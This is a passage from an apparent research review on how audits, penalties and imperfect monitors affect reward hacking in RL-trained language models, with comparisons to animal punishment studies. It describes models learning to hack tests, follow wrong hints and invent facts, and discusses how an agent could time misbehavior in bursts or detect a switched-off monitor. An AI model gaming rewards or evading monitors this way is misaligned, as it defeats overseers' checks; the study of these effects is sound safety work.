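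With one audit per minute, a gain of 1 per act and a penalty of 10, the payoff per minute falls to about −4.7 as the rate of acting rises to 2.2 acts per minute, then increases and becomes positive above 9. An agent limited to fewer than 9 acts per minute would therefore do best to stop, while one capable of 20 would earn about 10.5 per minute at full speed, because only one act in 21 would bring a penalty.

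A learner that improves by small steps may not find the better end of the range. If it adjusts its rate according to the total payoff, it will lower any rate below 2.2 and raise any rate above it. For a language model that learns from separate responses, the turning point is 9 instead. Each additional hack makes an audit slightly less likely to catch the other hacks, but this benefit goes to the other responses, and each response's update uses only its own reward. The update therefore depends on whether g exceeds the current average penalty, Cλ/(λ + m). Hacking declines below a rate of 9 and grows above it, so a fixed number of audits works much better if auditing starts before hacking has spread.

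Baum's formula also allows for acts that come in bursts. Bursts lower the rate of punishment for a given number of acts, because several acts can occur before the next audit is due. For example, with one audit and two acts per minute, acts that occur at random without bursts bring 0.67 punishments per minute. Doubling the parameter that represents bursts lowers this to 0.5. An agent that makes many decisions in one episode could learn to act in bursts to reduce how often it is punished.

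### Which laboratory results need more than incentives

The same kind of calculation explains why pigeons that received food on an interval schedule and shocks on a ratio schedule slowed down without stopping. If each delivery of food is worth F and becomes available at a rate μ, a bird that pecks m times a minute earns Fμm/(μ + m) and loses pCm. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best rate:

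m = μ(√(F/(pC)) − 1)

This formula leaves out the effort of pecking, but it has the right shape. If food is available once a minute and is worth 400 times the average shock per peck, the best rate is 19 pecks a minute. If shocks come four times as often, the best rate falls to 9. Stronger shocks have the same effect, and the bird should stop completely once pC reaches F. The audit calculation also accounts for the all-or-nothing responses of Kaufman's students. A reinforcement-learning agent with the same payoffs should show both patterns if it follows average rewards closely.

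Baum objects that explanations of this kind show which rate is best but give no mechanism for how an animal would reach it. The objection is weaker for a trained model, because the policy gradient is such a mechanism. However, the audit example shows that the policy gradient can still stop at the wrong end of the range of rates.

Players of the planet game may have avoided frequent, mild attacks more than rare, severe ones because of limited sampling, risk-seeking about losses, or both. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also push a model to avoid frequent, mild penalties more, although nothing suggests that people rescale their losses in this way.

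A developer could tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time. If rare penalties fail because of sampling, smaller steps and more updates should make them work as well as frequent ones. If they fail because of the division by the standard deviation, using larger groups or removing the division will help, but further training with the same group size will not.

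## Mathematical analysis: delay, blame and what happens when penalties stop

The last calculations treated misbehavior as one choice followed by one score. A real response contains hundreds or thousands of choices, and the penalty usually comes after the last of them. Credit assignment means working out which choices caused the penalty. Pignatelli, Ferret and van Hasselt (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as learning from limited experience how much an action influences an outcome, when the feedback is often late and noisy and contains little information about causes.

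### Ways to pass a penalty back

The simplest way is to give every step the score of the whole episode. A language model writes one token, or fragment of text, at a time, and the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The update for one response is therefore

Δθ ∝ (R − b) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where R is the reward after any penalty, b is the baseline, aₜ is the token at step t and sₜ is the text before it. The same R − b multiplies every term, so a response that scores below the baseline has all its tokens pushed down with equal weight. GRPO works this way.

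A trainer can also use a discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward by γ for each step between the action and the reward. Jensen gives three interpretations of discounting: the agent may prefer rewards that come sooner, the episode may have a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step, or discounting may only be a tool for reducing noise. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all language-model training sets γ to 1. A smaller γ would shrink the final reward more for long responses and so favor short ones. A final penalty would instead favor long responses, because a model could shrink the penalty by writing more after it misbehaved.

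Another option is a value function, usually a second network that predicts the return from the text so far. When all the reward comes at the end and γ is 1, the advantage of a token is the change in that prediction:

Aₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

On a task that ends in success or failure, this is how much the token changes the probability of eventual success, as *TPPO* (2026) explains. If misbehavior lowers the expected return, an accurate value function falls as soon as the model misbehaves, long before any penalty arrives.

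Finally, if a monitor can locate the misbehavior, the trainer can subtract the penalty at that step alone. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, argues that models that score each step of a response, which people usually call reward models, are a form of credit assignment.

### A penalty 900 steps late

Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, the model may misbehave at step 100, and any penalty comes at the end. As in the earlier example, misbehavior earns a reward of g = 1, and the monitor catches it with probability p = 0.4 and subtracts C = 5 from the reward. The table shows how much of a penalty counts against step 100 and how much counts against step 990, which had nothing to do with the misbehavior.

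| Method | Step 100 | Step 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-episode return, γ = 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.99 | 0.0006 | 4.5 |
| Penalty at the flagged step only | 5 | 0 |

With γ = 1, the delay makes no difference to the expected gradient. At any step, ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) averages to zero over the choices the model might make there, so rewards that don't depend on the choice at step 100 drop out on average. What remains is the same as for a single choice:

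m(1 − m)(g − pC) = −m(1 − m)

where m is the probability of misbehaving at step 100. The formula contains no delay, so on average a penalty at step 1,000 deters as well as one at step 101.

A longer wait usually adds noise, though, because the model makes more choices in the meantime and their results count toward the same score. If each of the 900 later steps adds an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, they add 9 to the variance of the return, on top of the 6 from the penalty itself. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a learner then needs about 60 examples instead of 24 to measure the disadvantage of misbehaving to within half its size. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times lower in an episode of 100 turns than in one with a single turn.

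With γ = 0.99, the result depends on when the gain arrives. In the coding task, the gain and the penalty are both part of the final score, so discounting would shrink both. Misbehavior's average advantage would still be negative but about 8,500 times smaller, so noise would easily hide it. If the gain came immediately and only the penalty came late, the average penalty after discounting would be about 0.0002, compared with a gain of 1. C would have to exceed about 21,000 to deter misbehavior.

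Discounting also changes which behavior the penalty discourages, much as delay does for Moffitt's car thief. Suppose the model ends its response with an honest account of its shortcut, which makes the monitor more likely to flag the response. Because the account comes just before the penalty, training with γ = 0.99 would teach the model to leave the account out, but would teach it almost nothing about the shortcut.

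Discounting works better when rewards arrive throughout a sequence. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a case, where γ = 0.99 adds a little bias but greatly reduces noise.

PPO usually combines the value function with later outcomes. A change in the prediction l steps later is weighted by λ^l, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives 0.95 as a common default for λ. After 900 steps the weight is about 10⁻²⁰, so in practice the penalty affects step 100 only if the value function already falls at that step.

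The value function may not learn to do so, because trainers often use the same fading signal to train it. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, identified this as one reason PPO fails on long responses. They made two changes, training the value function in advance and setting its λ to 1 while allowing a smaller λ for the policy. A model's score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 5.6 to 49.0, and both changes were needed.

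A local penalty can work better when the trainer knows which step contains the fault. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gave each kind of reward its own discount factor. A low factor made a penalty for repetitive text more effective, while the reward for a correct answer needed a high one. A local penalty relies on the monitor to find the right step. If the monitor flags a later sentence that describes the misbehavior, the trainer penalizes the description instead of the misbehavior.

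None of these methods can use a penalty that arrives after the trainer has computed the update. If an audit finds a hack a week later, the weights have already moved toward it. The audit affects the weights only if someone adds the penalty to the stored episode's return and trains on that episode again, correcting for the older policy that produced it. In animals, a delay of seconds removes much of punishment's effect. With γ = 1, a delayed penalty keeps its full average effect if it arrives before the trainer scores the episode, however long the delay.

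### Blame for innocent steps

Whole-episode credit also makes steps that did not cause the penalty less likely. In Zhang's example, an agent calls the wrong tool at turn 3 and then acts correctly for dozens of turns, but the correct turns receive the same penalty as the mistake. In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured this effect on mathematics questions. They sampled eight responses to each question, made a single GRPO update from the same starting weights, and checked how much more likely the correct responses had become. Some had become barely more likely or less likely. When they left out the part of the update that made wrong responses less likely, the likelihood of many correct responses rose several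 times as much. The smallest gains came on questions where the wrong responses were nearly right, or were right but in the wrong format, and so shared steps with the correct ones.

Reducing the penalties on those shared steps improved results in models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. But removing all negative updates lowered one model's average performance by 1.3 percent, so the penalties were useful overall even though some fell on the wrong steps.

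Some misplaced blame averages out. Suppose a model opens a certain file in half its responses, whether or not it misbehaves. That step appears equally often in penalized and unpenalized responses, so the pushes on it cancel over many samples. If R − b has a standard deviation of 1.5, the average of n pushes has a typical error of 1.5/√n, and reducing that error to 0.05 takes 900 samples.

Averaging doesn't help when a harmless habit tends to accompany misbehavior. Suppose half of a model's responses misbehave, and the model writes a certain kind of comment in 80 percent of those and in 20 percent of the honest ones. If training removes the misbehaving responses and changes nothing else, the comment's frequency falls from 50 to 20 percent. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation from evolutionary biology describes such changes.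 For a trait that can be read from the response itself, it becomes

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

where s measures the trait in a response and ω is the factor by which the update multiplies that response's probability. If responses with the trait become less likely, the covariance is negative and the trait declines. More samples give a more accurate estimate of the covariance but don't make it smaller.

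Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. The prompts included another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Agreeing could still increase the reward during training because, with four options, a suggestion that is right half the time is better than a guess.

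A trainer can locate blame more precisely by running the model several times from different points in a response. If continuations from just before step 100 rarely bring a penalty and those from just after it often do, that step is the likely cause. Zhang describes methods like this for mathematics. They take extra computing time, and with agents the trainer also has to restore files, web pages and anything else the agent may have changed.

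### When penalties stop

After a developer freezes the weights, unpunished hacks leave θ unchanged, so hacking cannot recover through learning.

If training continues without the monitor, the penalty drops out of the expected gradient:

dJ/dθ = m(1 − m)g

This is positive, so misbehavior grows back, but slowly when m is small. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the general rule for policies of this kind, in which the gradient for each action is its probability multiplied by its advantage. With a small step size η, the number of updates that m needs to return to 50 percent is approximately

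[1/m − 1/(1 − m) + 2 ln((1 − m)/m)] / (ηg)

The table applies this formula with ηg = 0.1 and batches of 256 responses.

| m when penalties stop | Misbehaving responses in the first batch, on average | Updates until m reaches 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 26 | 130 |
| 1 percent | 2.6 | 1,080 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.26 | 10,100 |

Each tenfold reduction in m makes the return roughly ten times slower. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, speeds up the return, but the push toward a rare hack is still proportional to m. In groups of 16 where g is 1 and the honest responses all score the same, the division makes that push about four times as strong.

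An act that never appears in the samples gets no direct update. If a hack has a one-in-a-million probability per response, a run of 102,400 responses has only about a 10 percent chance of containing it.

Recovery can be slow even without sampling noise. Mei and colleagues used exact gradients in an example with three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the best action started at a probability of 1 percent and the second best at 5 percent, the policy first moved toward the second best and took more than 7,000 updates to leave it. When those two starting probabilities were swapped, the policy learned the best action quickly. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs tasks in which the best action keeps getting rarer early in training, and the longer this lasts, the harder it is for the action to recover.

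Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* includes a case closer to reward hacking, in which honest work succeeds 80 percent of the time and hacking always succeeds. A policy that starts with a low enough probability of hacking learns honest work first, but shifts to hacking if training continues long enough. When updates use small samples, a few early hacks can start this shift much sooner.

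Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found lasting avoidance in small agents trained with PPO to reach goals on a grid. A penalty related to nearby threats made the agents give up a valuable goal behind a lava-lined corridor for a safer, less valuable one. After Prasad removed the penalty and continued training, they chose the valuable goal only 20 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for agents that had never received the penalty. They rarely entered the corridor, so they had little chance to learn that it was now worth entering. Adding a reward for reaching the corridor failed for the same reason.

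Prasad then penalized the safe route and gradually reduced the penalty to zero. This forced the agents to try the corridor, and they kept choosing the valuable goal 93 percent of the time afterward. Behavior that depended on an extra reward, such as repeatedly returning to a checkpoint, disappeared soon after the reward stopped. The agents were performing that behavior constantly, so they learned from every episode that it no longer brought the extra reward.

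A hack that has become rare on one kind of problem can also return through training on a similar kind where it still appears and earns reward, because the same weights produce the model's responses to both. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an approximate rule in which the size of this effect is also proportional to the rare hack's own probability, so its return still starts slowly.

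### Persistence after different schedules

Intermittent punishment often makes rats persist longer when punishment later becomes continuous. The two-action policy cannot show this effect. Its only weight, θ, equals ln(m/(1 − m)), so two policies with the same m have the same θ. The expected update depends only on m and the current values of g, p and C, not on past penalties. Suppose one policy was trained with a penalty for every act and another with a penalty for one act in 20, and both now misbehave 1 percent of the time. Misbehavior will then follow the same average path in both policies, rising if the penalties stop and falling if every act is penalized.

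A fair test of recovery therefore has to compare policies that have the same m when penalties stop. Suppose two policies begin at 50 percent and train for 200 updates with g = 1, C = 5 and η = 0.1. If every act is penalized, m falls to about 1.4 percent. If 40 percent of acts are penalized, it falls to about 6.4 percent. After the penalties stop, the first policy needs about 800 updates to return to 50 percent, and the second needs about 200. The schedule affects recovery here only through how far m fell, so a policy that reached 1.4 percent in any other way would also need about 800 updates.

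Many models of animal learning have a similar limitation. According to *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, models that adjust a prediction after each error, including related reinforcement-learning models, do not explain long-standing findings on extinction and recovery.

### What could preserve the effect of a schedule

The schedule could matter if an agent remembers recent outcomes. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* describes an agent by Redish and colleagues that used the time since its last reward to tell situations apart. Like animals, the agent took longer to stop responding after partial reward than after continuous reward, because the end of reward is harder to detect when rewards are only occasional.

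People may rely on memory in a similar way. In *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* (2013), partial rewards made people somewhat more likely to keep choosing an option after the rewards stopped, but much less likely to choose it while the rewards continued. A model in which people pick the option that had given the best rewards after similar recent outcomes could explain both results. It fit best when "similar" meant the same sequence of the last four outcomes.

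A language-model agent could have this kind of memory if the monitor's warnings appeared in the text it read during a long episode. If the monitor catches 40 percent of violations, it has a 0.6 percent chance of missing ten in a row, so ten unpunished violations are strong evidence that it is off. If it catches 5 percent, that chance is 60 percent, and ten unpunished violations are only weak evidence. An agent that had learned to use this information could resume misbehaving sooner after frequent penalties than after rare ones, even if its weights were frozen.

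Two models with the same m can also differ elsewhere in their weights. Geodesic simulated three policies that were indistinguishable in training but started with different mixtures of aligned and misaligned motives. They behaved differently on new tasks, because training had rewarded both motives equally. Two penalty schedules could leave models that hack equally often on the training problems but at different rates on others. In a large network, the weights determine how strongly an update on one response affects another, so the two models might recover at different speeds even on the training problems.

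The optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, can also store some history. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps a running average of recent gradients and divides it by the square root of a running average of their squares. With typical settings, the first average covers about ten updates and the second can cover about a thousand. The gradient average can therefore keep making misbehavior less likely for a few updates after the monitor is gone.

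The penalties' effect on Adam's running average of squared gradients could last longer and depend on the schedule. A 5 percent chance of losing 40 and a 40 percent chance of losing 5 have the same average loss, but the rare penalty's root-mean-square size is about 2.8 times larger. If penalties on single responses make up most of the gradient, Adam would at first take smaller steps after the rare, heavy schedule, and misbehavior would return more slowly. A developer could check for this by resetting Adam's averages when the penalties stop and seeing whether the difference disappears.

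## Simulated learners tested on punishment and extinction schedules

Simulations can show whether a standard learning rule is enough to produce the effect of a punishment or extinction schedule. If a simple learner without fear responds to a schedule as rats or people do, a trained model may too. If researchers had to add a memory or a changing learning rate to get the effect, a trained model should show it only if something in the model has the same function.

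### Rare fines and small samples

Erev, Ingram and colleagues (2010), in *Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement*, simulated four agents that each decided 200 times whether to obey a rule. Breaking the rule saved 2 points but could bring a fine. The agents learned only from the results of earlier choices. On each trial, an agent went through these steps:

1. It either chose at random or relied on experience. The chance of a random choice was ε^((t−1)/(t+√T)), where t is the trial number and T is the total number of trials. With ε = 0.1, this falls from 1 on the first trial to about 12 percent on the last.
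2. If it relied on experience, it drew a small sample of past trials. The sample always included the latest trial, and the rest came at random from the whole history.
3. It valued each option at w × (the option's average over all past trials) + (1 − w) × (its average in the sample).
4. It chose the option with the higher value.

Erev and colleagues took their main settings, including samples of at most eight or nine trials and a w of 0.25, from earlier experiments with people. They then compared two ways to allocate 200 punishments. Under uniform enforcement, the enforcer fined one violator per trial, so an agent had only a one-in-four chance of a fine when all four broke the rule. Under the other policy, the enforcer fined every violation until all 200 punishments were used. Each fine was 3 points under both policies.

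The agents broke the rule in 79 percent of choices under uniform enforcement and in 10 percent when the enforcer punished every early violation. Random choices would account for about 9 percent, so nearly all the remaining violations under the second policy were random, and most of the punishments went unused. With a budget of only 20 punishments, the violation rate was 83 percent, because the budget ran out before the agents learned to obey.

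Another test varied the probability of detecting a violation and set the fine at 3 divided by that probability, so the average fine per violation stayed at 3. This test used somewhat different learners, which could sample up to 20 trials and explored less. The last two columns show how often the learners broke the rule.

| Detection probability | Fine | Punishing all early violations | Uniform enforcement |
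|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 54 percent | 60 percent |
| 0.3 | 10 | 29 percent | 62 percent |
| 0.7 | 4.3 | 16 percent | 77 percent |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 11 percent | 80 percent |

Under the early-punishment policy, a learner that followed average payoffs would obey in every row, because a violation gains 2 points and loses 3. The simulated agents came close to full obedience only when detection was frequent. The enforcer probably did not run out of punishments in the top row. The agents made 800 choices in total, so a 54 percent violation rate is 432 violations. If a tenth of those were detected, the enforcer would use only about 43 of its 200 punishments.

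Small samples can explain the pattern. Suppose every trial in a sample shows the result of breaking the rule. About 40 percent of samples then contain no fine when the detection probability is 0.1, compared with fewer than 1 percent when it is 0.9. In a sample without fines, every violation gains 2. The average payoff of a violation over all trials is −1, so with the w of 0.3 used in this test, the agent values a violation at 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 2 = 1.1 and breaks the rule. By the same formula, the average fine per violation would have to exceed about 6.7 to deter this agent.

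Under uniform enforcement the trend reverses, and rare fines of 30 deterred more violations than frequent fines of 3.3. This happened even though violations usually brought a net gain, because the agents shared one punishment per trial. The reversal may occur because an agent that stops after a heavy fine gathers no new experience to offset it. The advantage of frequent detection therefore depends on the enforcement policy as well as on the learner.

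People also give rare losses too little weight when they learn about them from experience. In a 2003 experiment that Erev and colleagues describe, most people preferred a 10 percent chance of losing 32 points to a sure loss of 3, although the gamble's average loss was larger, at 3.2. Another study found that people underweight rare events more as the probability falls.

Like one of these samples, a small training batch can miss a rare penalty altogether. But the simulated agent draws a new sample for every choice and takes whichever option looks better in it, so a sample without fines can mislead the agent as easily on the last trial as on the tenth. In policy-gradient training, errors from missed penalties tend to cancel over many updates. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a closer parallel, because it keeps a heavy penalty from counting at its full size.

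Erev and colleagues also tried two reinforcement-learning models that adjust their tendencies step by step. The results from both favored punishing early violations, but the paper reports no detection test for them.

The main simulation correctly predicted people's behavior. Eighty students played a similar game in groups of four, without instructions about payoffs or punishment. They chose the forbidden button 67 percent of the time under uniform enforcement and 8 percent when the computer punished every early violation. Erev and colleagues had not fitted the settings to these students, which makes the agreement more convincing. But the computer detected every violation, so the experiment did not test rare detection. The planet game provides better evidence on that point, because its players avoided frequent, mild attacks more than rare, severe ones.

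Erev and colleagues then applied the idea to seven university exams, each held in two rooms. In one room of each pair, the proctors waited 50 minutes before drawing up a seating map, which left them free to warn cheaters early. Students in that room reported less cheating in all seven exams, though nobody measured the cheating itself.

### Extinction and the return of old behavior

Temporal-difference learning is a standard rule that keeps a predicted value for each state. After each step, it moves the prediction toward the reward received plus the predicted value of the next state. When a reward stops coming, the prediction falls toward zero. Redish and colleagues argued in 2007 that this rule treats extinction as unlearning and so cannot explain renewal, in which an extinguished behavior returns when the animal goes back to the place where it learned it. If the old value is gone, going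 back should not restore the behavior.

Their solution was to let the agent split one state into two. When rewards repeatedly fall short of the prediction, the agent treats the situation as a new state and learns a separate, low value for it, while the original state keeps its high value. When the original surroundings return, the agent recognizes the old state and resumes the old behavior.

In *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs*, Walther, Diekmann and colleagues (2021) obtained renewal without splitting states. Their agent used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimated the value of each action from camera images, and a replay memory, which stored past experiences so that the network could train on them again. The program did not label the images by context.

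One of their tasks used punishment. The agent had to cross a maze that contained a shock zone, and entering the zone cost 20 points. The experiment had three phases:

1. Under red light, the zone was active, and the agent learned to go around it on about 80 percent of trials.
2. Under white light, the zone was harmless. The agent kept avoiding it at first and later walked through it.
3. Under red light again, the zone was still harmless, but the agent went back to avoiding it until it learned that the zone was safe there too.

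During the second phase, the replay memory still held experiences of shocks under red light and of safe crossings under white light. Training on both led the network to represent the two contexts differently. When Walther and colleagues cut the memory from 5,000 experiences to 150, the agent still learned to avoid the shocks but showed no renewal. Renewal was strongest when the agent explored by choosing randomly about 30 percent of the time.

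Walther and colleagues compared their agent with Redish's in a simpler maze with rewards only. Some of Redish's agents never stopped the old behavior, and the rest changed abruptly on the first trial without the reward, which animals do not usually do. The comparison may favor the newer agent, because Redish and colleagues had designed theirs for different tasks.

*Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior* (Kappel and Cheng, 2025) found the same dependence on memory in a more detailed maze, again with rewards only. Agents that could replay all their experiences showed renewal when the lighting changed between phases, but not when it stayed the same. Agents that could replay only the last five trials learned where the reward was but showed no renewal.

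GRPO normally discards its responses after using them and has no replay memory of this kind. Suppose a developer penalizes a behavior on one kind of problem and then trains only on another kind, where the behavior is harmless and earns reward. The second stage could weaken what the model learned in the first, because no stored examples maintain it. Mixing both kinds of problem in every batch might preserve that learning, as the replay memory does. The direction of the effect also matters, because avoidance returned in the shock maze, whereas the rats that moved out of the chamber where they had been punished resumed the punished behavior.

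### Why occasional rewards make behavior last

After rewards stop, behavior that was rewarded only some of the time often outlasts behavior that was rewarded every time. Psychologists call this the partial-reinforcement extinction effect. A simple learning rule predicts the reverse. Let V be the predicted value of an act, r the reward and α the learning rate:

V ← V + α(r − V)

If a reward of 1 comes with probability q, the learned value V settles near q during training. After n trials without reward, it falls to q(1 − α)ⁿ, where α is the learning rate. If α is 0.08 and the agent gives up once V drops below 0.12, it gives up after 9 trials if a quarter of its actions were rewarded in training, and after 26 if all of them were. In *Value Learning and Arousal in the Extinction of Probabilistic Rewards*, Song and Fellous (2014) also found that extinction in a full temporal-difference model always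 took longest when rewards had been most reliable.

They reversed the order by multiplying the learning rate by a variable they called arousal. Arousal starts high if the agent had confidently expected the reward, because the missing reward is then more surprising. In the simple rule, if arousal equals q and stays there, V falls to q(1 − αq)ⁿ after n unrewarded trials. The agent now takes 37 trials to give up if a quarter of its acts had been rewarded, and still takes 26 if all of them had been.

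In Song and Fellous's full model, arousal faded during extinction. The effect appeared only after long training and only if arousal faded very slowly. It disappeared when arousal could also vary during training, so Song and Fellous had to keep arousal constant in that phase. After shorter training, the model persisted longest when the reward had been moderately likely. Similarly, ten rats that took food from tweezers kept trying longest after finding food on half of the trials.

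Lowe, Almér and colleagues (2017), in *Affective–associative two-process theory*, added a separate expectation that a reward will not come, to explain why two similar experiments had opposite results. In one, rats learned to press one lever after a sound that always led to food, and another lever after a sound that led to food half the time. The response to the less reliable sound lasted longer. In the other experiment, people applied the same rule after either of two signals, and their responses to the more reliable signal lasted longer.

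In Lowe and colleagues' model, the expectation that food will not come becomes linked to the lever that delivers food only half the time. Once all food stops, both sounds produce this expectation, which makes pressing that lever more likely. The people had a single correct response for both signals, so the expectation could not favor one response over another. The model reproduces both results, but it needs one network to learn the size of the reward, another to learn about its absence, and links from both expectations to the responses.

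Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell (2024), in *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, proposed that responding without reward builds up an inhibition separate from the original habit. An animal that was rewarded only occasionally already has some inhibition when extinction begins, so each further unrewarded response adds less and responding declines more slowly. An animal that was always rewarded starts extinction with no inhibition and builds it up quickly.

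Seitz and colleagues tested a new prediction from this explanation by training pigeons with two colored signals that each led to food on a quarter of trials. For one signal, they removed the response key on the trials without food, so the birds could not peck and build up inhibition. As the model predicted, only the other signal produced the extra persistence. The researchers had to set the model's learning rate for inhibition far below its rate for reward, because with equal rates inhibition soon outweighed the habit. Even with the lower rate, after enough training the model would stop responding to an occasionally rewarded signal, which real animals do not do.

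Models can also produce the effect through beliefs or memories. In *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* (2019), it comes from changes in the learner's beliefs about which hidden state it is in. In *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, Hochman and Erev propose that people recall what followed similar sequences of outcomes. On this account, someone who was rewarded only some of the time keeps trying for longer after rewards stop than someone who was always rewarded, because only the first person remembers runs of poor results that ended in a good one.

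Hochman and Erev also found that the overall effect of unreliable rewards can reverse. The option they wanted people to choose first gave either 9 points every time or an even chance of 17 or 1, and later dropped to 1 point. When the alternative gave 5 points, unreliable rewards lowered the promoted option's share of choices over the whole experiment from 50 to 34 percent. When the alternative gave only 2, unreliable rewards raised that share from 51 to 58 percent.

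That experiment also shows that a model can fit one experiment's results well and still fail to predict another's. A standard reinforcement-learning rule with two adjustable settings had fitted the overall choice rates in Hochman and Erev's first experiment slightly better than their memory model, which has one. But the standard rule predicted similar behavior under both reward schedules in the second experiment, while the memory model predicted the reversal.

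At least five different additions can therefore make a model persist after occasional rewards. Each is sufficient under some settings, but this doesn't show which one animals use. Predictions of new results are stronger evidence. Seitz and colleagues made one about the missing key, and Song and Fellous correctly predicted that a drug that suppresses dopamine neurons would slow extinction and that one that activates them could speed it up. The drug evidence depends on an indirect argument that suppressing the neurons' overall activity makes their signals of surprise stand out more.

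All these explanations concern rewards that stop, and most don't cover punishment. The simple rule can be applied to punishment, but there too it wrongly predicts how long the rats persist. Suppose an act brings a reward of 1 and a punishment subtracts 2. Under the rule, a rat punished a quarter of the time learns to value the act at 0.5, and a rat never punished values it at 1. If every act is then punished and the learning rate is 0.1, the value falls below zero after 4 trials for the first rat and after 7 for the second. In the experiments, the rats with a history of occasional shocks persisted longer, so a learner that follows this rule would need some addition to behave like them.

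### Avoidance that outlasts the penalty

Avoidance can continue after a penalty ends without any such addition. Agents that Prasad trained in July 2026 kept avoiding a dangerous corridor after the penalty for approaching threats ended. Prasad produced seven patterns of behavior, each with one adjustable change to the reward or the discount factor, and named them after disorders such as anxiety, depression and addiction.

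The pattern named after post-traumatic stress is the closest to operant punishment. A square on the short route to the goal delivered a shock, and the agents learned to take a long detour. After Prasad removed the shock and continued training, they took the short route only 20 percent of the time. A fading penalty on the detour raised this to 90 percent, much as it had in the corridor task. The agents kept taking a detour that worked, without any special memory for trauma or separate rule for extinction.

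Lasting avoidance is one case of a broader problem, since things other than a penalty can also leave an agent stuck with a choice it no longer has reason to make. Prasad made some agents discount the future heavily, and they learned to take a small, near reward. When Prasad restored normal discounting and trained them further, they still never chose the larger, more distant reward.

Prasad also tested whether the penalty had to depend on what the agent was doing. In the corridor task, agents with the strongest penalty for nearby threats always avoided the risky route. Prasad then shuffled the penalties among moments in training, so that they were just as large and frequent but no longer depended on whether a threat was near. Agents trained this way, or in two other ways that removed the dependence, avoided the route at most 20 percent of the time. But Estes's rats pressed less even when the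 shocks came regardless of their pressing. The agents had no equivalent of fear, through which unrelated penalties could have suppressed their behavior.

Each test of removing the cause used only five training runs, and Prasad did not compare the seven patterns with data from people or animals. The patterns named after depression and addiction appeared again in a three-dimensional environment, but Prasad could not test the one named after anxiety there because ordinary agents already avoided the threat completely.

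Prasad varied the size of the penalty but did not compare rare, heavy penalties with frequent, light ones of the same average size. The study therefore cannot show whether the penalty's schedule affects how long the avoidance lasts.

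## Experiments that train language models against imperfect monitors

In experiments with language models, researchers can set the penalty exactly and count the hacks a monitor misses, so they can check the calculations against real training. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on three tasks and repeated every condition with ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems. The model found the flaw in each task during training, without instructions or examples that encouraged it to cheat.

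One was the coding task. In another, the model answered medical questions in which patients hinted at a diagnosis, and the hint was wrong half the time. An answer that matched a physician's earned 1.0, but a wrong answer that matched the patient's hint earned 0.5. In the third, the model wrote short biographies, and the score gave double weight to the number of facts. Without a monitor, the model learned to agree with mistaken patients and to make up facts. A checker could confirm 23 percent of the claims in its biographies before training and 11 percent afterward.

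### Monitors that miss hacks at random

The simulated monitors allow the cleanest comparison with the mathematics because their errors are random. The table extends the earlier calculation for 90 percent accuracy to the other monitors, again assuming that 35 percent of honest attempts succeed.

| Monitor's accuracy | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
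| 90 percent | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 70 percent | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| 50 percent | 2.00 | 0.05 |
| No monitor | 3.50 | 1.55 |

Honest work earns a higher average reward than hacking only under the 90 percent monitor. The 50 percent monitor lowers the average reward for both options by 1.5, so hacking keeps its full advantage of 1.95.

Wong and colleagues found that models hacked less when monitors were more accurate, and the models' performance after training was consistent with these expected rewards. When misses are random, a model therefore seems to respond to intermittent penalties much as the expected-reward calculation predicts. But the average penalty also rose with accuracy, so this comparison has the same ambiguity as the pigeon experiment on punishment frequency.

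### Monitors with blind spots

The two real monitors did worse. One was the probe that reads the model's activations, and the other was a judge, a much larger language model that scored each response for signs of hacking. Before training, the judge classified 86 percent of held-out responses correctly and the probe 76 percent. Yet most runs with either monitor ended in hacking, and random-error monitors with 70 percent accuracy did at least as well.

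Both real monitors were too weak to make hacking less rewarding than an honest attempt, even before the model adapted to them. The judge caught 67 percent of hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5 percent of other responses, so the average reward was about 1.48 for a hack and 1.45 for an honest attempt. With the probe, the averages were about 1.97 and 1.26. The judge's weakness was hard to see from its overall accuracy because most of its errors were missed hacks.

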